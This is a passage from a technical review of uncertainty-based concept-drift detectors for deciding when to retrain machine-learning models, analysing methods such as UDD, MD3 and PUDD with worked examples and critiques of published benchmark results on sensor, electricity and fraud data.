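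ADWIN also needs a value for δ. Baier and colleagues set aside the 10% of the stream that followed the initial training data and adjusted δ until ADWIN raised one alarm there. If it raised none at the initial setting, they used the default of 0.002. This step needs no labels, but it assumes that one alarm is the right number for that stretch of data.

The same scheme can use other signals and tests. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) measures uncertainty as the variance across several networks and monitors it with ADWIN or KSWIN.

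### A fixed threshold on average uncertainty

A simpler trigger compares recent uncertainty with a fixed reference. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) monitors the difference

ΔH = average entropy of recent inputs − average entropy of reference inputs

An operator could retrain whenever ΔH exceeds a chosen threshold. The reference inputs should come from normal conditions but not from the training set. Seldon's *Model Uncertainty*, the documentation for a drift detector in the software library Alibi Detect, warns that a model may be more confident on its training data. Using that data as the reference would then make ordinary new inputs look like drift.

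Because the reference is fixed, small increases add up, and this trigger can catch a slow drift that ADWIN would detect late. However, the user again has to choose a window length. Suppose entropies normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits and the threshold is 0.1 bits above the reference. The average of 100 independent values has a standard error of 0.05, so it exceeds the threshold by chance about 2% of the time. With 400 values, the standard error is 0.025 and false alarms are very rare, but a real change takes longer to show up in the average. Seldon replaces the threshold with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the recent and reference uncertainties.

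A threshold can also apply to single predictions. Daouk, Becker and colleagues studied a classifier of kidney images in *Robust by Design* (2026). They computed the entropy of the classifier's prediction for each image in a labelled test set and chose the threshold that best separated right predictions from wrong ones, about 0.247. Entropy was a fairly good guide to mistakes, since a wrong prediction had higher entropy than a right one in about 84% of pairs.

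Their system uses the threshold to choose images for retraining, not to decide when to retrain, but the results suggest a problem for both uses. They retrained the model five times, each time with one additional image. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1%, yet the best threshold fell to values between 0.024 and 0.237, depending on the image. A threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next, even if both are equally accurate. An operator would have to reset it after each retraining, which requires labelled test data. The reference average in ΔH also needs updating, but that requires no labels.

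*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) likewise sets entropy thresholds on validation data to flag predictions about unfamiliar machine conditions as untrustworthy. Ensembles flagged the unfamiliar data best. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) uses uncertainty to schedule calibration of drifting sensors.

### Margin density and a check before retraining

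The share of predictions flagged as uncertain might show whether to retrain, although a single flag is not enough. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) built *margin density drift detection* (MD3) on this idea in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. MD3 counts the inputs that fall in the margin, the region near the classifier's decision boundary.

For a two-class model that gives probabilities, they placed an input in the margin if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.5, so that the likelier class had a probability of no more than 75%. For a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side, the margin is a band along that boundary. The *margin density* is the share of inputs in the margin. MD3 works as follows:

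1. Use the training data to estimate the normal margin density, the normal accuracy, and the standard deviation of each.
2. Update a moving average of the margin density with each new input.
3. Suspect drift if this average is more than a set number of standard deviations above or below normal. The experiments used two.
4. Ask for labels for the next batch of inputs. Retrain on them only if accuracy is also more than that number of standard deviations below normal.

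For example, if the density is normally 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, MD3 triggers a request for labels when the average rises above 0.14 or falls below 0.06.

Falling margin density triggers an alarm because a shift can move inputs out of the margin while the classifier gets more of them wrong. In one artificial test, such a shift raised the error rate by 41 percentage points while the support vector machine's margin density fell by 72. An operator who uses ADWIN to monitor errors can safely skip retraining after a fall in the error rate, but skipping it after a fall in uncertainty could mean missing serious drift.

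UDD also reacts to both rises and falls in uncertainty, but it doesn't check accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a harmful fall from one that follows a successful retraining. Because UDD already obtains recent labels after every alarm, an operator could first test the current model on those labels and retrain only if accuracy had dropped.

In a 2017 test, MD3 needed only a small share of the labels and lost little accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic compared it with a detector that had every label, on four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data. MD3's accuracy was lower by 1.3 percentage points on average with a support vector machine, and by 0.9 points when a group of decision trees monitored the margin. It needed labels for 5% to 19% of each stream after the initial training. It raised one false alarm on each of the two spam streams, but the accuracy check prevented unnecessary retraining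 both times.

MD3 also ignored irrelevant changes in a test on six other data sets. Halfway through each, the experimenters shuffled the features that mattered least for the classification. MD3 raised no alarms, whereas a detector that compared input distributions raised at least one on every data set.

Margin density failed to reveal drift when all the features shifted together and the inputs stayed far from the decision boundary. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density hardly changed. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare in practice.

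Uncertainty-based triggers are still in use. Seldon offers a margin count as an alternative to entropy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitor disagreement between models, aiming to raise few alarms for shifts that do not harm performance.

### How closely uncertainty follows error

Turbofan engines provide a recent test on simulated sensor data. NASA's C-MAPSS data set contains 21 sensor channels from engines that run until they fail, and a model has to predict how much useful life remains. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, measured the correlation between uncertainty and error for four methods. The table also gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

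| Method | Correlation of uncertainty with error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 0.38 | 0.142 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.46 | 0.092 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | 0.54 | 0.078 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.61 | 0.061 |

The *variance output* is an extra network output trained to predict the size of the network's own errors. *Temperature scaling* adjusts a model's confidence with a constant chosen after training. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant cannot change the correlation between uncertainty and error, so if Wang applied temperature scaling this way, the gap between 0.38 and 0.46 must have another cause, such as differences between training runs.

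Even at the ensemble's 0.61, many confident predictions have large errors and many uncertain ones have small errors. Averaging over many predictions removes some of this noise, so a detector can work with a signal that is a poor guide to any single case.

Good calibration alone does not show that a model's uncertainty rises with its error. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) trained a network with a variance output on C-MAPSS data, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.5% to 95.2% of cases. Intervals of constant width could achieve the same average coverage without indicating which predictions were worst.

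Baier and colleagues sorted predictions on real data streams into ten groups by uncertainty. Errors in numerical predictions grew as uncertainty rose, and classification accuracy was highest in the most certain group and lowest in the least certain. They left out one data set of network connections because its entropies were too skewed to divide into ten groups.

These comparisons rank predictions against each other, but a trigger needs average uncertainty to rise over time when average error rises. If drift doubles every error and leaves every uncertainty unchanged, the correlation between error and uncertainty stays the same, but a detector that monitors uncertainty has no change to detect.

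In the security company's classifier, uncertainty rose when recall, the share of a class that the model correctly identifies, fell. Van Heeswijk tracked the average entropy for each predicted class and compared it with recall. Around the turn of the year, recall suddenly dropped for several versions of the model, and their uncertainty peaked. Changes in the input data were a poor guide to the model's performance, since it stayed accurate for months while its inputs changed noticeably.

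Results under controlled shifts are less encouraging. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measures how well uncertainty correlates with error on artificial data. Under a strong shift, the correlation was 0.83 for an ensemble and 0.45 for Monte Carlo dropout. Under a mild shift, it was 0.04 for the ensemble and 0.42 for dropout. The ensemble probably did poorly under the mild shift because its members had learned nearly the same function, so they made the same mistakes and did not disagree. Its lead on the turbofan data may therefore not carry over to small drifts.

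*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. It compares the networks' uncertainty on fastback cars with their uncertainty on two less familiar body styles, notchbacks and estate cars. On notchbacks, the smaller change, errors grew by about 5% with Monte Carlo dropout while uncertainty fell by about 1%. With an ensemble, errors grew by about 4% and uncertainty by less than 1%. Across the three methods tested, a notchback had a 45% to 56% chance of having higher uncertainty than a fastback, so uncertainty barely distinguished the two. For estate cars, the larger change, the chance was 65% to 88%, with the ensemble highest.

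## Which changes can errors reveal, and which can uncertainty reveal?

How closely uncertainty follows error depends on the kind of drift and on how the operator estimates uncertainty. Some changes affect both signals, some only one, and some neither. A classifier with a single input can show why.

### Four changes to a simple classifier

Suppose a classifier identifies a gas from a single sensor reading between 0 and 1. It predicts acetone below 0.5 and toluene above it. It gives the more likely gas a probability of 70% within 0.1 of this boundary and 95% elsewhere. These probabilities are accurate, so it gets 30% of the readings near the boundary wrong and 5% of the others. One reading in five lies near the boundary, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The predictive entropy is 0.88 bits near the boundary and 0.29 bits elsewhere, so the average is 0.41 bits.

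Now consider four separate changes:

- *Inputs move towards the boundary.* The share of readings near it rises from 20% to 60%.
- *Labels flip far from the boundary.* Readings above 0.9, which make up 10% of the stream, used to indicate toluene and now indicate acetone. The readings themselves are distributed as before.
- *Inputs move to where the model is confidently wrong.* Readings above 1, a range absent from the training data, replace those near the boundary. The model gives toluene a probability of 99% there, but the gas is always acetone.
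- *Inputs move to an equally easy region.* Many readings below 0.4 give way to readings above 0.6.

| Change | Error rate | Average entropy | Error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.41 bits | 10% |
| Inputs move towards the boundary | 20% | 0.64 bits | 20% |
| Labels flip above 0.9 | 19% | 0.41 bits | 10% |
| Inputs move above 1 | 24% | 0.25 bits | 4% |
| Inputs move to an equally easy region | 10% | 0.41 bits | 10% |

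The last column assumes that the new model learns the best possible prediction for every reading. When inputs move towards the boundary, errors and uncertainty both rise, and ADWIN can raise an alarm on either. Retraining does not help in this case because the readings are inherently ambiguous.

The flipped labels nearly double the error rate without affecting the entropy. With 2,000 values on each side of the change, ADWIN's variance-based threshold is about 0.07 at the default δ, so the 0.09 rise in the error rate is enough to trigger an alarm. Retraining would remove all the extra errors, but an operator who monitors only entropy would see no reason to retrain.

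Readings above 1 reduce accuracy the most, yet they make the model look more certain than before. UDD could still react because it also responds to falls in uncertainty, but a rule that retrains only when entropy exceeds a threshold would miss the change. If readings above 1 always came from acetone, this is virtual drift.

When the readings move to a region that is equally easy to predict, the model doesn't need retraining, and neither its errors nor its uncertainty triggers it. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the readings would raise a false alarm.

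### Why no label-free signal can detect the flipped labels

A better uncertainty estimate would not have detected the flipped labels. Any uncertainty computed without labels is a function of the input X and perhaps of some random numbers R, such as the choice of units that Monte Carlo dropout switches off. Write it as U = g(X, R). For any value u,

P(U ≤ u) = Σ p(x) · P(g(x, R) ≤ u)

where the sum runs over all inputs x. The labels do not appear on the right-hand side. If the model and p(X) stay the same, every term stays the same, and so does the distribution of U.

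The argument also applies to whole sequences of uncertainties. If the inputs arrive in the same statistical pattern as before, the uncertainties do too, so any test's chance of detecting the flipped labels is just its false-alarm rate. This limit may not apply to a model that keeps learning from new labels, because the labels change the model, but monitoring such a model depends on labels.

The same limit applies to other label-free methods. Sethi and Kantardzic describe their margin-based detector as tracking changes in p(y|X) "vicariously", which can work only when the inputs also change. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) makes the same point about unsupervised detectors in general.

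Newer methods with formal guarantees assume that the true labelling rule has not changed since training, so their guarantees don't cover changes to that rule. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, draw many random versions of a network's last layer and record the largest share of inputs on which any version disagrees with the deployed model. They raise an alarm when this share is unusually high compared with held-out data. Their proof that such disagreement corresponds to a loss of accuracy requires the labelling rule to stay fixed. Even when it does, the method can fail if the deployed model was poorly trained.

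### Do labels change without the inputs changing?

Baier and colleagues acknowledge that UDD cannot detect a change in labels alone. They argue that in most real-world settings, labels do not shift without some change in the inputs. Their artificial tests do not check this, since they created real drift by changing the feature distributions.

The assumption is plausible for an ageing sensor, whose readings shift as a whole, and for images, but less so for tabular data about people and transactions. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in p(y|X) are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome.

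A lender, for example, may know an applicant's income, debts and credit score, but not how the economy will develop. Suppose a model gives a group of applicants a 5% chance of default, and in a recession 10% of them default. If the new applicants look like the old ones in the lender's data, the entropy of each prediction is still 0.29 bits, but the model's predictions that they will repay are wrong twice as often. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues name the economic context as a cause of this kind of drift, and add that inputs and labels change together in many real applications. In a recession, for instance, more applicants might report lower incomes, which a label-free detector could detect.

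In fraud detection the inputs usually change, but perhaps too little for ADWIN to detect from the model's uncertainty. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) locates the drift in the fraudulent class, where criminals adapt to the detection system. Suppose 2 in 1,000 transactions are fraudulent and all the fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers. The entropy of a two-class prediction lies between 0 and 1 bit, so this can change the average entropy by at most 0.002 bits. When ADWIN compares two windows of 2,000 values each, its detection threshold is at least 0.010 bits whatever the variance, so a change this small would not be enough to trigger it.

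Harmless changes can move the inputs much more than harmful ones. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of buying habits that vary with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. An uncertainty monitor could therefore react to Christmas shopping and miss a new type of fraud.

The overall error rate is not much better here, since it rises by at most 0.2 percentage points even if the model misses every fraud. A bank would do better to monitor the share of confirmed frauds that the model caught. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that fraud studies mostly diagnose drift from rising errors. To find drift earlier, it measures shifts in the inputs of Belgian card transactions. This can work only when drift noticeably alters the inputs.

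The assumption behind UDD is therefore reasonable for many sensors and doubtful for credit and fraud. Even when it holds, UDD can fail, because the change in inputs must also alter the model's average uncertainty. If the inputs move to a region where the model is equally certain on average, and the labels flip at the same time, a detector that monitors uncertainty will miss the change.

MD3 checks labels after an alarm, and *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes the same, but this misses any change that causes no alarm. The operator therefore needs some labels even when there has been no alarm. In the example with flipped labels, a random sample of 200 labelled readings would contain about 20 errors before the change and 38 after it. A rule that retrains at 30 or more errors would detect the change about 94% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2% per sample.

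### When uncertainty moves before errors

Uncertainty can also change before the error rate does. Suppose the sensor measures only toluene, and as it ages its readings slide from 0.9 to 0.55. The classifier's probability for toluene falls from 95% to 70%, so the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.88 bits. Every prediction is still right, and errors begin only when the readings fall below 0.5. An operator who monitors entropy therefore gets a warning before the error rate rises.

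The error rate can also stay constant because two changes cancel out. Suppose labels flip for readings above 0.95, which make up 5% of the stream. At the same time, readings near the boundary become less ambiguous, and the classifier now gets only 7.5% of them wrong. The flip adds 4.5 percentage points to the error rate and the clearer readings remove 4.5, so the rate stays at 10%, although a retrained model could reach 5.5%. Entropy does not reveal this change either, because the inputs are the same.

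Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose a signal for such cases. Their *PU-index* (Prediction Uncertainty Index) is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label:

uᵢ = 1 − f(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If the model gives toluene a probability of 80% and the gas is toluene, the index is 0.2. If the gas is acetone, it is 0.8. Two theorems compare histograms of this index with error rates:

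- *Theorem 1.* If two windows of data have identical histograms, and right and wrong predictions are in separate bins, the windows have the same error rate. The proof is short, because adding up the bins for wrong predictions gives the error rate.
- *Theorem 2.* Two windows with the same error rate can have different histograms. In the counterexample, one window has half its values below 0.1 and half above 0.9. The other has half between 0.1 and 0.2 and half between 0.8 and 0.9. With two classes, both have an error rate of 50%.

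Lu and colleagues also prove that labels can change while the inputs and the error rate stay the same, as in the example where two changes cancel out. They conclude that the PU-index is at least as sensitive to drift as the error rate.

That conclusion does not extend to UDD or any other label-free trigger, because the PU-index needs the true label. In a two-class problem, an entropy of 0.72 bits means that the index is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the label is needed to tell which. Theorem 1 is false for entropy, because the flipped labels above 0.9 raise the error rate from 10% to 19% but leave the histogram of entropies unchanged. The PU-index is better understood as a measure of error that also records how wrong or how narrowly right each prediction was.

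### PUDD and its results

The detector built on this index, PUDD, works on chunks of labelled data, usually 1,000 cases each:

1. Compute the PU-index for every case since the last alarm.
2. Split these chunks into an older and a newer part, at every possible point.
3. For each split, group the older part's right predictions into bins by their PU-index, starting from five bins. Put all wrong predictions into one further bin.
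4. Count the cases from each part in each bin, and use Pearson's chi-square test to compare the two sets of counts.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value over all splits is below a threshold. Then discard the older data and adapt the model.

In the example where two changes cancel out, right predictions with an index of 0.05 fall from 76% to 71.5% of all predictions, and those with an index of 0.30 rise from 14% to 18.5%. Wrong predictions stay at 10%. With exactly these shares and 2,000 cases on each side, the chi-square statistic is 15.2 and the p-value is about 0.0005, below a threshold of 0.001.

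Because of its extra bins, PUDD needs more data to detect a change that affects only the error rate. At a significance level of 0.001, the statistic has to exceed 20.5 with six bins, but only 10.8 if the test just counts right and wrong predictions. The theorems do not cover this effect because they compare exact histograms, whereas a detector works with samples.

PUDD also tests many splits but, unlike ADWIN, does not correct for their number, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. On a stream of 45 chunks without any alarm, it runs 1 + 2 + … + 44 = 990 tests. If each p-value is accurate, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 1% at a threshold of 0.00001. This limit rises to 99% at 0.001 and exceeds 100% at 0.1, so it is of little or no use at those thresholds.

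Lu and colleagues tried these three thresholds and found that smaller ones did better overall. They interpret this as a sign of high sensitivity to drift, but fewer false alarms would explain it at least as well. They leave the automatic choice of a threshold to future work. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) addresses this problem and proves that a threshold that changes over time can outperform any fixed one.

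Three of the data sets are real: 58,000 flights that may be delayed, 45,000 electricity prices that rise or fall, and 29,000 hourly power-supply records. The table compares ADWIN on errors with PUDD at the middle threshold, 0.001. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over 100 runs. Under incremental training, the model also learns from every chunk, whether or not there is an alarm.

| Classifier | Training | Airline: ADWIN / PUDD | Electricity: ADWIN / PUDD | Power supply: ADWIN / PUDD |
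|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Incremental | 61.7 / 63.2 | 71.9 / 74.9 | 71.1 / 72.2 |
| Naive Bayes | Incremental | 50.2 / 53.0 | 68.9 / 70.9 | 70.1 / 71.6 |
| Decision tree | Incremental | 60.4 / 61.6 | 74.0 / 73.8 | 71.7 / 71.8 |
| Neural network | Only on alarm | 59.4 / 60.2 | 69.7 / 69.0 | 66.0 / 70.4 |
| Naive Bayes | Only on alarm | 54.7 / 49.5 | 68.3 / 59.3 | 68.8 / 71.2 |
| Decision tree | Only on alarm | 61.2 / 59.9 | 74.3 / 69.8 | 68.8 / 71.2 |

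PUDD won eight of nine comparisons under incremental training but just four of nine when the model trained only after an alarm. The second setting matters more for a retraining trigger because the alarms alone determine when the model learns. On the electricity data in that setting, ADWIN beat PUDD at all three thresholds with every classifier.

Across all eight data sets, five of them artificial, Lu and colleagues rank PUDD first in 17 of 24 cases with incremental training and 15 of 24 without it. These counts give PUDD an advantage because they use the best of its three thresholds, while each rival has one setting. The comparison also does not control for how often each detector retrained, which may explain some of the differences.

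### What late labels change

Like the error rate, the PU-index requires labels, so it can reveal a change earlier than the error rate does, but not before labels arrive. In fraud detection, labels often take about a week. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which the bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

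Suppose a model makes 100 predictions a day and every label arrives 30 days late. After 2,000 stable predictions, the sensor ages, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% and average entropy from 0.41 to 0.64 bits. This time the readings are not inherently ambiguous, and a new boundary would bring the error rate back to 10%. If the observed averages match the true ones, ADWIN again needs about 670 new values to detect the rise in errors but only about 100 to detect the rise in entropy. The error alarm therefore comes 37 days after the change, including the 30-day wait for labels, and the entropy alarm comes after 1 day.

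Suppose retraining takes 1,000 labelled cases from after the change, which the model has seen after 10 days. The operator either waits for their labels or pays experts who can label them in 2 days. Each day of delay costs 10 extra errors:

| Monitored signal | Labels for retraining | Alarm | New model | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Arrive after 30 days | Day 37 | Day 40 | 400 |
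| Errors | Experts, 2 days | Day 37 | Day 39 | 390 |
| Entropy | Arrive after 30 days | Day 1 | Day 40 | 400 |
| Entropy | Experts, 2 days | Day 1 | Day 12 | 120 |

The early alarm prevents 270 errors if the operator can buy labels. Otherwise it prevents none, though the operator can still respond by sending doubtful cases to a person in the meantime. For the labels that flip above 0.9, however, ADWIN on errors raises an alarm after about 39 days, and entropy gives no warning.

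Simonetto and colleagues studied delays with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where labels arrive after 10 days and a new model takes another 28 days to pass its checks. Their simulation adds both delays after every alarm, including alarms from detectors that monitor uncertainty. This is right for a bank that cannot speed up its labels, but a label-free alarm then gains no time over one that needs labels, as in the third row of the table.

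The delays changed which detector did best on the bank's transactions. The Page-Hinkley test on errors had the highest MCC without delays, at 0.591, while HDDM-W, a detector that gives recent errors more weight, had the highest with them, at 0.587. An uncertainty detector had one setting among the best compromises between accuracy and number of retrainings, with and without delays. On loan data from LendingClub, it had none in either case. On electricity prices with the bank's delays, no trigger did better than never retraining, presumably because each new model was already out of date when it went into use.

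Label delay is less of a problem when it affects all cases alike. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the measured error rate then only lags behind the true one. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the measured rate is also biased. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its error rate leaves out the good customers it turned away. The model's uncertainty is available for every applicant, so it can reveal a shift among rejected applicants that the error rate would never show.

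## Is uncertainty as good a signal as errors on real sensor and electricity data?

To test how often real drift changes a model's uncertainty, Baier and colleagues ran UDD on two synthetic and ten real data sets in 2021. On the gas-sensor data, UDD led to about the same prediction quality as running ADWIN on the model's errors. On electricity prices, UDD did somewhat worse but needed less than a sixth of the labels.

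### Six policies to compare with UDD

After training on the first 5% of each stream and choosing δ on the next 10%, Baier and colleagues used the remaining 85% to compare UDD with six other policies:

- *No retraining* keeps the first model throughout.
- *Random retraining* retrains as often as UDD but at random times. The scores are averages over five repeats.
- *Evenly spaced retraining* also retrains as often as UDD.
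- *Limited KSWIN* compares the latest 100 values of each input feature with 100 older ones. If it raises more alarms than UDD, only the alarms with the smallest p-values count.
- *Unlimited KSWIN* retrains on every KSWIN alarm.
- *ADWIN on errors* retrains on every alarm and has no limit either.

An operator could not run limited KSWIN in practice, because the alarms can be ranked only after the stream ends. Baier and colleagues treat the two unlimited policies as upper bounds on performance rather than competitors to UDD, because those policies have no limit on how often they retrain.

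### No false alarms on synthetic data

The synthetic *Friedman* stream has ten input features, five of which affect the number to predict. *Mixed* is a classification stream with six features, two of them irrelevant. Baier and colleagues ran only UDD and unlimited KSWIN on these streams:

| Data set | Detector | Average delay | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | UDD | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
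| Friedman | KSWIN | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | UDD | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | KSWIN | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

KSWIN found the drifts two to five times sooner, but most of its alarms were false. Some came from the two virtual drifts in the Friedman stream, which UDD ignored. If each false alarm requires labeling 1% of the stream, KSWIN's 17 false alarms would require labeling 17% of it without any benefit.

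These tests are too small to show how reliable UDD is. The Friedman stream has three real drifts, and a detector with a 40% chance of finding each one would find all three 6% of the time. The drifts also suited UDD, because the experimenters created them by changing the inputs.

These tests also don't compare uncertainty with errors. *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method* (Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill, 2022) ran ADWIN on a network's errors on its own version of the Friedman stream, which also had three drifts. ADWIN found one drift and raised seven false alarms, even though δ had been tuned on a part of the stream that contained a drift. The stream and network differ from those of Baier and colleagues, so the gap between this result and UDD's perfect score may not be due to using uncertainty instead of errors.

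### Results on ten real data sets

Besides the gas and air-quality data, the real streams include hourly bike rentals in Washington and half-hourly electricity prices in New South Wales. For the electricity data, the model predicts whether the price will rise or fall. In four streams, optical sensors identify flying insects while the experimenters vary the temperature suddenly, slowly or in cycles. KDDCUP99 contains normal network connections and 22 kinds of attack. Rialto contains webcam images of buildings near the Rialto Bridge in Venice, in changing light and weather.

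The first two rows of the table give the RMSE (lower is better), and the others give the MCC (higher is better). The number of retrainings is in brackets, and evenly spaced retraining uses the same number as UDD.

| Data set | No retraining | Evenly spaced | UDD | ADWIN on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality (RMSE) | 1.170 | 1.231 | 1.151 (14) | 1.387 (12) |
| Bike sharing (RMSE) | 171.47 | 144.94 | 129.93 (5) | 127.07 (8) |
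| Insects, abrupt | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.516 (9) | 0.497 (9) |
| Insects, incremental | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.242 (4) | 0.251 (3) |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 0.292 | 0.483 | 0.522 (22) | 0.516 (23) |
| Insects, recurring | 0.114 | 0.197 | 0.208 (10) | 0.239 (13) |
| KDDCUP99 | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.964 (20) | 0.984 (61) |
| Gas sensor | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.484 (39) | 0.480 (49) |
| Electricity | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.436 (13) | 0.471 (45) |
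| Rialto | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 (14) | 0.600 (116) |

UDD beat error-based ADWIN on four of the ten data sets (air quality, gas and two of the insect streams). Several of the gaps are small, and Baier and colleagues give no standard deviations. Winter and colleagues later ran a very similar experiment five times with different random seeds. With Monte Carlo dropout, the MCC had a standard deviation of 0.044 on the gas data and 0.037 on electricity.

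If ADWIN on errors varies as much between runs as UDD, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.06 on gas and 0.05 on electricity. So UDD's lead of 0.004 on gas and its deficit of 0.035 on electricity could both be due to chance. Of the seven streams that both studies used, only Rialto and the recurring insect stream show a gap of more than two standard deviations by the same calculation, and ADWIN on errors did better on both.

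UDD needed far fewer labels than ADWIN on errors. The electricity stream has 45,312 cases, so 13 retrainings that each use 1% of the stream need at most about 5,900 labels. ADWIN on errors needs a label for every case in the last 85% of the stream, or about 38,500. An operator who pays for labels might well accept a slightly lower MCC to save that many.

UDD also beat both evenly spaced and random retraining on all ten data sets, so its timing seems to have helped, though the amount varied. On the gas data, random retraining raised the MCC from 0.255 to 0.472, which is 95% of UDD's improvement. On electricity, random retraining raised it from 0.139 to 0.372, or 78% of UDD's improvement.

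Retraining at badly chosen times can be worse than retraining at random times. Limited KSWIN reached an MCC of only 0.325 on the gas data, although it retrained 39 times, as did UDD and both controls. Its most significant alarms probably clustered around a few large shifts in the sensor readings, which would have left the model out of date for other parts of the data.

### Whether the comparison was fair

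Baier and colleagues tuned δ for UDD on each data set but used the default settings for ADWIN on errors. This favours UDD, since the best δ for errors may also differ between data sets. UDD did need some tuning, because the scale of its uncertainties varies with the task and the number of classes.

ADWIN on errors had the advantage of retraining more often than UDD, 45 times against 13 on electricity and 116 times against 14 on Rialto. The two controls match only UDD's number of retrainings, so they cannot show whether errors gave better timing or just more retrainings.

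On electricity, more retraining may be the better explanation. Unlimited KSWIN had the highest MCC there, 0.511, with 269 retrainings, although it monitored neither errors nor uncertainty. Repeating the last label is also known to be right about 85% of the time on this stream. If rises and falls are about equally common, that corresponds to an MCC of about 0.70, well above that of every policy Baier and colleagues tried.

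Repeating the last label works only if labels arrive immediately, so it can't replace UDD when labels are scarce. But a model can do well on the electricity data by staying close to the latest prices, whether or not its trigger finds the real changes. A high score on this data is therefore weak evidence that a drift detector works.

### Why retraining made air-quality predictions worse

In the air-quality data, the model predicts benzene concentration from five gas sensors in an Italian city, along with temperature and humidity readings. When ADWIN monitored the model's errors, it triggered 12 retrainings, which raised the RMSE from 1.170 without retraining to 1.387, a 41% increase in mean squared error.

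ADWIN's choice of times was not the main problem, since retraining at random times gave almost the same RMSE as ADWIN, 1.383. Retraining at evenly spaced times gave 1.231, and unlimited KSWIN, which retrained 19 times, gave 1.304. Only UDD improved on never retraining, by less than 2%, and its 14 retrainings needed labels for up to 14% of the stream. Retraining in this way therefore usually increased the error, and UDD did little more than avoid the increase.

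One likely cause is the small amount of new data. Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill count 8,991 hourly records in this data set. If Baier and colleagues used about as many, the original training data covered less than three weeks in March, and each retraining added less than four days. If the weather or traffic was unusual on those days, the network could learn a pattern that no longer holds a week later.

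Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, address the problem of how long to wait before retraining after abrupt drift. They point out that ADWIN and KSWIN can indicate when a change happened but not how much new data a model needs to learn from it. Retraining too early risks fitting noise, and waiting too long keeps the old model in use.

Their method, CALIPER, predicts each new value from similar situations since the alarm. It allows retraining once there are enough of these situations and closer matches consistently predict at least as well as more distant ones. On four data sets, it matched or beat retraining on the best fixed amount of new data. They did not test it on the air-quality stream.

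The seasons may be another cause. The sensors age, but the weather also changes and partly changes back, so a model trained in March may become accurate again later. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, trained models on the first 12 weeks of this data to predict carbon monoxide and left them fixed. One of them had a mean squared error of about 0.18 in the last two weeks, although every model averaged above 0.4 over the whole test period. A model retrained on a few days of winter data could lose some of this accuracy when winter ends.

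ADWIN may also have raised alarms when retraining could not help. Air pollution in Italian cities is worst from November to February, and if errors are roughly proportional to the pollutant concentration, they grow in winter even when the model is as good as it can be. ADWIN then detects a real change in the errors that retraining cannot remove.

Missing values are a less likely cause. The data set marks them with −200, and Landers removed the rows with this marker. If even one benzene value of −200 had remained in the test data and the model had predicted an ordinary concentration for that row, the RMSE would have been above 2.

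### When a correct alarm does harm

Retraining can also do harm after a correct alarm. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) generated 2,000 streams of 1,000 cases from four synthetic sources. Each stream had one abrupt drift near the middle. Their models learned from every case and restarted from scratch after each alarm.

Detection helped when the drift was severe, as on the Sine stream, where the labels flip. On the SEA stream, where the drift is mild, models did worse when the detector found the drift than when it found nothing. A model that keeps learning can adapt to mild drift without a reset, which discards knowledge that is still useful.

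False alarms had a similar effect. Vaquet and Hinder examined 36 combinations of stream, model and detector. More false alarms were associated with significantly higher error in 26 and with lower error in two, both of which used ADWIN. Baier and colleagues kept the original training data after each alarm, so their retraining was less drastic than a reset. Even so, mild drift combined with many retrainings would fit the air-quality results.

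Retraining can also help on sensor data. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that models of a chemical production process quickly got worse without regular retraining, and that more frequent retraining almost always helped. It recommends retraining after every five batches of material.

### A second study of the air-quality and gas data

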